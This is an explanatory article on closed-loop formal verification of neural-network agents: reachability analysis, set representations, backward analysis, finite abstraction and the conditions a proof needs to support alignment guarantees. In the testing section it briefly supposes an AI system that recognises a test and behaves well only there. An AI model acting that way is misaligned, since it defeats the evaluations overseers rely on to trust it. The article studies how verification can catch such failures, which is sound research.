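# How far closed-loop verification of neural agents can scale toward alignment guarantees

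## Neural agents in a loop with an environment, and what it means to verify them

Closed-loop verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves when it repeatedly acts on its environment. A typical result is that a vehicle starting anywhere in a given region will not collide within five seconds. The field is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers specify exactly what a system must do and then prove that it does. Chip designers use such proofs routinely. Proofs about neural networks are newer, and most of the networks researchers have verified in a loop are small controllers for simulated cars, aircraft and pendulums.

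AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Developers rely mainly on training and testing, neither of which rules out a failure that nobody has seen yet. A proof could rule out such failures if its assumptions hold. Researchers don't yet know whether proofs about small controllers can be extended to guarantee the goal-directed behaviour of large models.

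### The loop and its parts

A neural agent is a neural network that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions. The network computes a function from observations to actions, called its policy. Some policies have a memory, which the network updates at every step. The environment has a state, usually a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Each action changes the state, which changes what the agent observes next, so the agent and environment form a closed loop.

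A proof needs an environment model, which is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) uses a set of states and a transition function t. If the network picks action act(s) in state s, the next state is t(s, act(s)). The agent has no memory and observes the whole state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) lifts both restrictions and allows for uncertainty by modelling the environment's response as a set of possible next states, any of which may occur. A gust of wind or an erratic driver can be modelled this way, as a range of possibilities without probabilities.

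A trajectory is the sequence of states that the loop passes through from one initial state. If the environment is uncertain, one initial state has many trajectories. The specification is the formal statement to prove about all of them, and the horizon is the number of time steps that the proof covers. Many specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In the notation of *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the task is to show E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M satisfies the property P in the environment E. Hosseini and colleagues take "satisfies" to mean that every trajectory from every initial state obeys the formula.

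Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a typical case. One car follows another, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The state holds the position, velocity and acceleration of both cars, and the gap between them starts anywhere from 79 to 100. Then the lead car brakes. The informal question is whether the cars collide within the next five seconds, or 50 decisions. Even in this simple case, the formula is someone's translation of that question, and it is stricter. It requires that the gap never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. At a speed of 30 this minimum is 52, so a follower that closed to 40 would violate the specification without a collision.

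A much smaller loop can be checked by hand. Its state is a single number x between −1 and 1. The agent's action is a = −0.5 ReLU(x), and the environment changes the state to x + a. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks built from ReLUs alternate this function with weighted sums, and this one contains a single ReLU. The specification is that x stays in [−1, 1].

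| Start | First action | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Positive states halve at each step. Negative states stay where they are, because the ReLU outputs zero and the agent does nothing.

Open-loop verification proves a relation between the inputs and outputs of the network alone, for one pass, without modeling the environment. For the small network, it can prove that every input in [−1, 1] produces an action between −0.5 and 0. This remains true if the same network acts on an environment five times as sensitive, where the next state is x + 5a. But the specification fails in that environment, because starting at x = 1 leads to −1.5 in one step.

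The difference between open-loop and closed-loop verification matters in practice. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype used 45 small neural networks to give turning advice once a second. One much-studied open-loop property requires the networks to command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that this does not prove that the aircraft miss each other, which also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise a few seconds later. In one of the failures they found, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

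### Testing and proof

A test runs the loop from a chosen start and records the trajectory. Engineers can test only a finite number of trajectories, but the set of possible trajectories is usually infinite. Suppose a fault in training caused the small network to push x out of the interval from starts between 0.80000 and 0.80001 but behave normally everywhere else. One random start in 200,000 falls in that range, so a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 99.5 per cent of the time.

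A proof covers all the starting states at once. For the network without the spike, two cases are enough. If x is zero or positive, the next state is x/2, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If x is negative, the next state is x. In both cases the next state is in [−1, 1], so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof holds for infinitely many starting states and any number of steps, and it doesn't require running the loop.

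Bak and Tran compared random simulation with a systematic method that works backwards from the collision states. They simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were closing in height, and only about seven ended in a near mid-air collision. In all of those, the controlled aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less. The systematic method found a failure at 964 feet per second. A safety team with only the simulations might well have concluded that fast aircraft were safe. The analysis also assumed favourable conditions (perfect sensors, advice followed at once, an intruder that flies straight), so noise or a slow pilot cannot explain the failures.

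Testing still gives statistical evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. If human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, the estimate may no longer hold. A more troubling possibility for alignment is that a system recognises the test and behaves well only there, in which case more samples from the same test do not help. A proof also depends on assumptions about the world, but they are explicit in the environment model, where other people can read and dispute them.

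The verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and answers yes or no. When the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, which is a trajectory that breaks the property (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). Many verifiers for neural networks can also answer "unknown". A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a different definition of completeness, which requires only that a verifier report every true property as true. Completeness in this sense is also easy to achieve alone, because a program can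 search for counterexamples and answer "true" whenever it finds none. It will confirm every true property, but also any false one whose counterexamples it missed. This kind of search is called falsification. It is good at finding bugs, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that it gives weaker assurance than verification. A guarantee requires soundness but not completeness, since an incomplete method only leaves some questions open.

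Most of this work is less than ten years old. In 2017 several groups, apparently independently, published tools that check ReLU networks in isolation, including Reluplex, the best known. In 2018 Akintunde and colleagues published a method for verifying the whole loop and tested it on a network that balances a pendulum. They knew of no earlier method that could give guarantees for such systems. A yearly friendly competition for closed-loop tools began in 2019 with three tools and five benchmark problems (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*), and held its eighth edition in 2026.

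### Three grades of alignment guarantee

The phrase "alignment guarantee" can promise very different amounts, and it helps to separate three grades.

At the first grade, the guarantee is that the agent avoids bad states that somebody has listed. The small loop has this guarantee because x never leaves [−1, 1]. A collision avoidance system that provably kept aircraft 500 feet apart would have it too.

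At the second grade, the agent completes a stated task. This is usually expressed as a reach-avoid property, which requires the agent to enter a goal region without entering an unsafe one on the way. Suppose the task in the small loop is to bring x within 0.1 of zero. From a start at 1, the agent succeeds on the fourth step, when x reaches 0.0625, but from −0.8 it never moves. So the loop fails at the second grade even though it passes at the first, and further proofs about the interval [−1, 1] would not have revealed the failure.

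At the third grade, the agent pursues what people intend, in situations nobody listed. This is close to what most people mean by alignment. It is difficult because some of these situations involve things the model has no variable for, and nobody has yet decided what the right behaviour would be in them. The number of situations is not the main obstacle, since a proof over an interval already covers infinitely many states. Dalrymple and colleagues favour proofs, but they accept that what people specify tends to differ substantially from what they intend, and that the difference matters most in unprecedented situations. Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, but that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment.

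### The argument from a proof to the third grade

A closed-loop proof supports a guarantee of the third grade if four conditions hold:

1. Model: the environment model covers deployment, so that whatever the real environment does is among the responses the model allows.
2. Specification: the formula says what people want, so that any trajectory that satisfies it is one they would accept.
3. Computation: the check finishes with a yes, from a sound method.
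4. Identity: the checked system is the one deployed.

Let D be the trajectories that can occur in deployment, M those of the verified loop, P those that satisfy the formula and W those that people want. If the model and identity conditions both hold, D is contained in M (written D ⊆ M). The computation shows that M ⊆ P, and the specification condition means that P ⊆ W. Together these give D ⊆ M ⊆ P ⊆ W, so the deployed agent does what people want until the end of the horizon.

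This reasoning is valid, so any doubt must concern the premises. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) identifies two of the weak points. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements", so a verified agent can still fail to be beneficial if the assumptions are false or the requirements do not capture what people wanted. The paper adds that nobody can verify the specification in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

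Each condition can fail even in the small loop. If the real environment also drags x down by 0.01 per step, an agent that starts at −0.8 leaves the interval on the 21st step, and the model condition has failed. If people wanted x near zero, the proof about [−1, 1] is correct but doesn't establish what they wanted. If somebody retrains the network after the proof and the weight changes from −0.5 to −2.1, an agent that starts at 1 moves to −1.1, outside the interval, and the identity condition has failed. That condition can also fail less noticeably. Szász and colleagues observe that verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change a sum.

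The computation condition is easy to meet here because one ReLU gives only two cases. Each further ReLU can double the number, so a single ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations in one pass. Verifiers avoid examining most of these, but the general problem is NP-complete even without an environment. If a check runs out of time or any of the other conditions fails, the agent may still be safe, but verification gives no reason to believe it is.

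At the first grade the specification condition is easy to meet, because the formula is just the list of bad states. At the third grade both the specification condition and the model condition are much harder to meet. The obvious way to meet the model condition is to widen the environment model until it allows more behaviour than could ever occur, which is normal practice in hardware and software verification but makes the computation harder. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic, a model that wide is likely to produce so many spurious counterexamples that the verification becomes useless, and that it may be impossible even to name all the variables the model needs. The rest of the text tests the four conditions, beginning with the methods that have to prove the specification holds.

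## Computing the set of states an agent can reach

The most direct way to prove a statement about every trajectory is to compute with sets of states instead of single states. The verifier propagates the whole initial set through the loop one time step at a time. Each step produces a reachable set, which contains every state the loop can be in at that time. If no reachable set up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for that period. This method, called forward reachability analysis, is the dominant approach to verifying neural agents in a loop. Its precision and the compute it needs often determine whether the computation condition holds.

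### Pushing a set through the loop

Computing an agent's exact reachable set is rarely feasible. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, point out that each combination of active and inactive ReLUs can add a separate convex piece to a network's exact output set, and the number of combinations can double with each ReLU. Early tools tracked each piece separately until there were too many, then merged them into larger shapes, often with large errors. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, represent all the pieces in one formula, with a binary variable for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. This gives exact sets, even for networks with memory, but the formula grows with each such ReLU, so they cap the number of binary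 variables and approximate the remaining ReLUs.

Most verifiers settle for an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains the true one. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in that shape.
3. Push the states and actions through the environment model, add every disturbance that the model allows, and enclose the result in a new shape.
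4. Compare the new shape with the unsafe set, then start again from it.

The method is sound by induction. The first shape contains all the starting states, and if one shape contains every state the loop can be in at that step, the next shape does the same for the next step. For a reach-avoid property, the verifier also checks that some shape lies entirely inside the goal region.

Physical systems also move between decisions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that bounds the network's action, holds it constant until the next decision, and encloses every state the system passes through in between. Without this last step, a proof covers only the moments when the network makes a decision, and a vehicle could still hit an obstacle between those moments.

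If a shape overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier returns "unknown", because the overlap may contain only states that the approximation added. This happens often with safe systems. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares three ways of computing the sets on six test cases, drawn from four small simulated systems without neural networks. Each state variable had to stay within 3.2 of zero for 100 steps and end within 0.5 of it. Simulations found no violations. Interval arithmetic returned "unknown" in all six cases, a method based on Taylor polynomials proved three cases safe, and one based on Chebyshev polynomials proved five safe. The "unknown" results for those five cases therefore came from weak methods, not unsafe systems. The sixth case, a pendulum, is still open because simulations cannot prove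 it safe.

After an "unknown" result, more work is therefore needed, either to tighten the shapes or to find a real counterexample. The verifier α,β-CROWN does both. It first searches for a violating input by gradient descent and computes bounds only if the search fails.

### Linking the action to the state

In the small loop from the previous section, the agent adds −0.5 ReLU(x) to the state x. The specification, that x never leaves its initial range [−1, 1], is true, but a crude shape can still make the proof fail.

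Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The state lies in [−1, 1] and the action in [−0.5, 0], so their sum lies in [−1.5, 1]. This interval is correct, but it is too wide to show that the state never falls below −1. The state could reach −1.5 only if the agent chose −0.5 when x is −1, and the agent chooses −0.5 only when x is 1. Storing the two intervals separately loses this connection between state and action. Each further step lowers the lower limit by 0.5, so after ten steps the interval is [−6, 1], while the true set is [−1, 0.001].

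Linear bounds preserve the connection by expressing the action's limits in terms of x. If the input of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its graph lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It lies above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For inputs in [−1, 1] and a lower slope of 1, this gives

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1).

The next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x), so the upper line for the ReLU gives a lower bound on the state, and the other way round:

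0.75x − 0.25 ≤ next state ≤ 0.5x.

Over [−1, 1], the left side is never below −1 and the right side is never above 0.5, so the first step gives [−1, 0.5]. This is the exact reachable set, and the specification holds. A second step gives [−1, 0.25], which is also exact. If the lower line had a slope of 0, the first step would give the looser set [−1, 1], which is still just tight enough for the proof.

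Linear bound propagation extends this calculation to whole networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains the version that α,β-CROWN uses, which works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU in the last layer with its lower line if the ReLU's weight in the output is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed those ReLUs and repeats the procedure layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The final bound has the form a·x + b, and the signs of a determine which corner of an input box minimizes it. The lines depend on l and u for each ReLU, which the verifier can compute by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

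A single pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, which developers compute constantly in training. The same calculation can include the environment's equations if each operation in them has linear bounds, as multiplication and the sine function do. However, every linear bound leaves a gap to the true function. In the small loop these gaps happen not to affect the limits, but in a deep network the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, and wider ranges require looser bounds.

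### How errors build up over time

Even if the verifier bounds the network perfectly, enclosing the states in a new shape at each step can add error. For example, an environment with two state variables might rotate the state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. If the initial states fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, the true reachable set at every step is a square of the same size, and no state is ever more than √2 (about 1.41) from the origin.

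Suppose the verifier can store only upright boxes. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends from −1.41 to 1.41. The verifier rotates this whole box at the next step, including the corners that contain no real states, and needs a box from −2 to 2. The width grows by a factor of √2 each step. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. After 20 steps it is 1,024 times as wide. An obstacle ten units from the center would stop the proof at the seventh step, although the real states never get more than 1.41 units from the center.

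Specialists call this the wrapping effect, and it occurs in realistic systems too. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) think it probably explains why their box-based verifier, CLIPPER, did worse than a rival on vehicles that turn. Xie and Alanwar saw a more extreme case in a loop whose true reachable sets shrink to a point. Once the box their program passed from step to step was about one unit wide, the computed sets exploded. More accurate polynomials did not help, because the error came from the boxes.

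One remedy is to compute several steps at once, expressing the later state directly in terms of the earlier one without drawing a box in between. For example, two rotations of 45 degrees make one of 90 degrees, which maps the square onto itself, so a verifier that handles the steps in pairs needs no larger box. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that longer blocks of steps give tighter bounds than single steps but require more computation. A block of ten steps contains ten copies of the network, one for each decision.

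### Shapes that preserve more information

The other remedy is to use a better shape, such as a zonotope. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The square has two generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The verifier rotates the square by rotating its generators, which introduces no error, however many times it is repeated.

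Coefficients also record connections between variables. In the small loop, let x be the coefficient. Kochdumper and colleagues enclose the ReLU in a zonotope, which is a band between two parallel lines. Here, the band gives ReLU(x) as 0.5x + 0.25 with an error of at most 0.25. The next state is then 0.75x − 0.125 with an error of at most 0.125, so it lies in [−1, 0.75]. Because the same x appears in both the state and the action, the calculation correctly lets them partly cancel.

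Zonotopes are always convex and symmetric, but the true sets are often bent. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can follow curves. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each neuron by a quadratic function and add the approximation error as an interval. For the small loop, the quadratic is (x + 1)²/4, which is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. The next state then lies in [−1, 0.625]. The description of the set grows with every layer, so for deep networks the verifier has to simplify it repeatedly.

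A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the error. It is accurate for smooth functions over small sets, but the polynomial is expanded around one point and may fail away from it. Xie and Alanwar study smooth switches of the form σ(x/τ), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and a smaller τ makes the switch sharper. A Taylor expansion around the interval's midpoint m converges only up to a distance of √(m² + π²τ²). At the switching point (m = 0) with τ = 0.25, this distance is 0.79. Beyond that distance, raising the degree makes the approximation worse. A Chebyshev polynomial has no such limit because it is fitted to the whole interval. In a loop with this switch, the proof failed at step 21 with the Taylor version, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps.

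This advantage depends on how wide the sets are. Xie and Alanwar also tested the two methods on TORA, a standard benchmark in which a neural network steadies a cart. With the published initial set, the results agreed to eight digits. The Taylor method failed only when the initial set was about 76 times as wide, and the Chebyshev method at about 102 times. Better polynomials let a proof cover a wider range of initial states, but they make little difference to problems that existing tools already solve.

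| Set representation | What it records | Main weakness | Small loop after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each variable | Loses all connections between variables | [−1.5, 1] |
| Zonotopes | Linear connections, through shared coefficients | Always convex and symmetric | [−1, 0.75] |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Curved connections | Grow with every layer | [−1, 0.625] |
| Linear bound propagation | An upper and a lower linear function of the input | Gaps add up in deep networks | [−1, 0.5] |
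| Taylor models | A polynomial in the initial state, plus an error interval | Unreliable over wide sets | Needs a smooth function, which the ReLU is not |

The ranking in the last column is specific to this loop. When the environment has nonlinear dynamics or many variables, polynomial zonotopes often give tighter sets than linear bounds.

Current tools combine these shapes in different ways. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the environment, so it can follow connections through the whole loop. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the environment. CROWN-Reach applies linear bound propagation to the network and analyses the environment separately, as does immrax, which builds on interval analysis. Separating the two analyses helps with large networks but loses some connections where they meet.

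Several earlier tools influenced this choice. The first version of Verisig translated a sigmoid network into extra equations of motion so that existing software for physical systems could analyse it. This added one state variable per neuron, and Verisig 2.0 switched to Taylor models. NNV supports several shapes, including star sets, which are like zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy linear inequalities. POLAR approximates individual neurons with Bernstein polynomials.

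None of these shapes removes the difficulty of high dimensions. Users of Taylor models often use shrink wrapping, which absorbs the error interval into the polynomial so that the interval stops growing separately. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), shrink wrapping itself introduces large errors in high-dimensional systems.

### Splitting the initial set

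When a proof fails, the verifier can split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyze each one separately. Many ReLUs then have inputs of only one sign, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them and uses loose bounds less often.

In the small loop, even intervals can prove that the state stays inside [−1, 1] for two steps if the starting range is split at zero. On [−1, 0] the ReLU outputs zero and the state does not move. On [0, 1] the action lies in [−0.5, 0], so the next state lies in [−0.5, 1]. The interval for this second piece grows to [−1, 1] at step two and to [−1.5, 1] at step three, where the proof fails. Splitting [0, 1] into halves delays the failure by only one step.

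The main problem is the number of boxes. If the verifier halves a box along each of its n dimensions, it gets 2ⁿ smaller boxes, or 64 for the six variables in the car-following problem. Three rounds of halving give about 262,000 boxes for that problem and about 69 billion for an aircraft model with 12 variables. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, which makes 262,000 boxes manageable but not 69 billion.

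Verifiers therefore try to split only where it helps. A simple rule is to cut the longest side of the box. A better rule uses the linear bound a·x + b and cuts the side with the greatest slope times length, since that variable adds the most uncertainty to the bound. Repeating this until every piece is settled is a form of branch and bound. In two dimensions, the extra computation can be small. Xie and Alanwar found that the Taylor method needed just two pieces, and twice the computing time, to cover an initial set near the limit of what the Chebyshev method could prove in one piece.

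Splitting works well when only a few variables matter, even if the network is fairly large. But splitting the range of each of n variables in half produces 2ⁿ sets, and no plausible increase in computing power would make that manageable for thousands of variables. An agent whose environment has that many relevant variables would need another way to keep the sets small.

### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from a target set and computes which states lead into it. If the target is the unsafe set, the agent is safe when none of those states is an allowed start. Bak and Tran found the ACAS Xu failures this way. A forward proof covers one initial set, whereas an engineer can use the backward set to distinguish safe starts from unsafe ones. Manganaris and colleagues compare the two uses.

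The earlier goal for the small loop was to bring x within 0.1 of zero. Positive states halve at each step and negative ones stay put, so the states that are in the goal after one step are those in [−0.1, 0.2]. For two steps the set is [−0.1, 0.4], and for four it includes everything from −0.1 to 1. The lower limit stays at −0.1 for any number of steps, so backward analysis shows that every start below −0.1 fails, however long the agent runs.

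When the environment is uncertain, a target has two backward sets, the states that may reach it and the states that must. Suppose a disturbance adds between −0.05 and 0.05 to the next state. A start in [−0.15, 0.3] may then reach the goal in one step, but only a start in [−0.05, 0.1] must reach it. To prove that the agent avoids an unsafe set, the verifier needs all the states that may enter that set, and an over-approximation is sound. To prove that the agent reaches a goal, the verifier needs states that must enter the goal, and it has to under-approximate them because including even one extra state could certify a start that fails.

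Backward analysis of neural agents is hard because a network has no simple inverse. A ReLU that outputs zero could have received any negative number or zero, so one output can correspond to an unbounded set of inputs. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis avoids inverting the network. It covers the state space with a grid and computes, for each grid point, how close the system comes to failure under the worst possible disturbances. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply it to agents that misjudge their own state, for instance because of a misleading camera image. They treat the misjudgement as one more disturbance, and they find their results less conservative than those of NNV 2.0. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so at 100 points per variable, four variables need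 100 million points.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) combines forward and backward analysis without such a grid. It divides the horizon into forward steps from the starting states and B backward steps from the target. The agent is safe over the horizon if every forward set avoids the unsafe states and the last one also avoids every state that could enter the unsafe set within B steps. The agent is certain to reach its goal if the last forward set lies inside the set of states from which it must reach the goal. Backward steps take more computation than forward steps, so at least three quarters of the horizon is forward. The analysis of a simulated car with a horizon of 50 used 47 forward steps, in blocks of ten or fewer, and three backward steps.

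Two new procedures compute the backward sets. For an over-approximation, an optimiser finds the smallest and largest values of each state variable from which the loop may enter the target. It first searches the whole operating region, which gives a loose box, then searches again inside each new box until the box stops shrinking much. For an under-approximation, the program samples states from this box and keeps those that certainly lead into the target. It then proposes a smaller box among them and accepts it only if a forward analysis confirms that every state in it reaches the target.

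On a simulated aircraft with six variables, the repeated search produced sets over 2,900 times smaller in volume than those of HyBReach-MILP, the best earlier tool, and took less time. The difference is partly because HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit and returned the looser bounds it had found by then.

The gains in total verification time are smaller and depend on the problem. Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, using networks of three sizes for each system. Forward analysis checks safety and goal-reaching in one run, while FABRIC needs a run for each. For the car, each FABRIC run was between four and eight times faster than the forward run, and the two together took less than half as long. With the largest network, the total fell from 49 minutes to 13. For TORA, which forward analysis solves in two or three seconds, FABRIC took about eight times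 as long. For the aircraft, FABRIC sped up the safety proof by about 1.7 times but slowed the goal proof, and the two runs together took roughly twice as long as forward analysis. Backward steps help most when the last few forward steps are slow to compute and the backward sets are quick to compute. The aircraft's six variables were already enough to cancel the gain.

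## Replacing a continuous system with a finite one

A reachable-set proof covers one initial set and one horizon, and the verifier has to start again if either changes. Finite abstraction avoids this by dividing the infinite state space into a finite number of cells. The verifier draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. A model checker, a program that searches finite graphs exhaustively, then decides whether every path satisfies the specification. Every real trajectory follows some path, so the method is sound.

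### Cells and arrows

In the small loop, positive states halve at each step and negative states do not change. Four cells of width 0.5 cover the interval [−1, 1]. Each cell includes its upper endpoint, and only the lowest cell also includes its lower endpoint.

| Cell | States | States after one step | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−1, −0.5] | [−1, −0.5] | A |
| B | (−0.5, 0] | (−0.5, 0] | B |
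| C | (0, 0.5] | (0, 0.25] | C |
| D | (0.5, 1] | (0.25, 0.5] | C |

The top cell leads only to the one below it. No arrow leaves the four cells, so x stays in [−1, 1] for any number of steps.

A small change to D can add an arrow to the graph. If D also contained 0.5, it would need an arrow to itself, because the state 1 leads to 0.5. The graph would then contain a path that stays in D forever, although every real trajectory leaves D within two steps. Loose bounds on the network have the same effect. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 0.75 for the next state from D, and because that range overlaps D, the graph would again need an arrow from D to itself.

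For a specification in LTL, the verifier translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks how much of the formula the trajectory has satisfied so far. The verifier then searches a graph whose nodes are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, the automaton for a robot that must keep returning to two offices has three states, so the graph can triple in size. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the combined graph can be exponentially larger than the original system.

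### Removing paths that no trajectory follows

Suppose the specification requires an agent starting in D to be at 0.25 or below after two steps. The agent meets it, because halving 1 twice gives 0.25. But the graph contains the path D, C, C, which shows only that the final state is somewhere in C, and C extends to 0.5. The model checker therefore reports a spurious failure, meaning one that no real trajectory produces.

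Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) removes such paths one at a time:

1. Search the graph for a path that violates the specification. If there is none, the specification holds.
2. Check whether a real trajectory follows the path and violates the specification. If one does, the specification is false.
3. Otherwise, split cells so that the path disappears, and search again.

Here the verifier can find where to split C by working backwards. To be above 0.25 after two steps, the state would have to be above 0.5 after one step and above 1 at the start, which is impossible. Once the verifier splits C at 0.25, D leads only to the upper half of C in the graph, the upper half leads only to the lower half, and the proof succeeds.

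Placing the cuts well also reduces the number of cells needed. For the earlier goal of bringing x within 0.1 of zero, cuts at −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 make six cells. Each cell above the goal leads only to the next one down, and the cell below −0.1 leads only to itself, so the graph gives the same answer as the backward analysis. An evenly spaced grid with boundaries at −0.1 and 0.1 would need 20 cells.

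### Predicate abstraction for neural policies

A predicate is a statement that is true or false in each state, such as x ≤ y. In predicate abstraction, a cell consists of all the states that agree on every predicate in a chosen list. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this to networks that choose among discrete actions in planning problems, such as stacking blocks or sliding tiles. Their method draws an arrow from one cell to another only if, in some state of the first cell, the network would choose an action that leads to the second.

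Each arrow requires a query about a single decision, so the query contains one copy of the network. Another method encodes a whole sequence of decisions in one query, with a copy of the network for each decision. In 12 hours, it checked at most seven steps on every problem except the simplest, a small racing game. Listing all the reachable states also worked only for the racing game and ran out of memory on the other problems.

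Adding predicates makes each cell smaller and the queries about the network faster, but adding too many makes the number of cells explode. The network helps with this second problem because it rules out the actions it wouldn't choose. With fine cells, verifying the network was sometimes faster than verifying the same system with every action allowed.

In 2022 the researchers supplied the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, find them automatically with CEGAR. They must handle a new kind of spurious path, in which each action is possible but the network would choose it only in another state in the same cell, not in the state the trajectory reaches. Their program then adds predicates that separate the two states.

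They tested 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The program proved 14 safe, found real failures in six, and left seven undecided after 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found the same six failures but proved none of the networks safe. The times for the block-stacking proofs show how quickly the problem gets harder:

| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 | 64 |
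|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 4 blocks, using costs | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 6 blocks, using costs | 40 minutes | 22 minutes | Undecided |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | 8 hours | Undecided | Undecided |

The costs are counters that go up when an attempt to move a block fails. Safety depends only on how many blocks are on the table, not on these counters. Yet proofs for four blocks took between 43 and about 300 times as long when the network used the counters. A verifier can easily leave out a variable that the network doesn't use, but otherwise it has to work out whether the variable could change a decision that affects safety, which probably explains the difference. This suggests that large general-purpose models would be hard to verify, since their decisions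 can depend on almost anything in their input.

### Bounding probabilities

Some environments are random, and in many of them failure is always possible, so it is more useful to ask how probable failure is. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents such an environment as a graph with a choice of action at each state and probabilities on the arrows. After abstraction, the states in a cell can have different transition probabilities, so one number per arrow is often not enough. An interval MDP gives each arrow a range of probabilities instead.

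Suppose the actuator in the small loop sometimes fails and leaves x unchanged, with a probability that rises linearly from 0.05 at x = 0.5 to 0.2 at x = 1. The arrow from D to itself is labelled with the range 0.05 to 0.2, and the arrow from D to C with the range 0.8 to 0.95. If we use the worst value at each step, the probability of still being in D after three steps is at most 0.2³, or 0.008. This bound is exact when x starts at 1 but far too high when x starts at 0.6, where the true probability is about 0.0005. Splitting D would give a better bound for the lower starting values.

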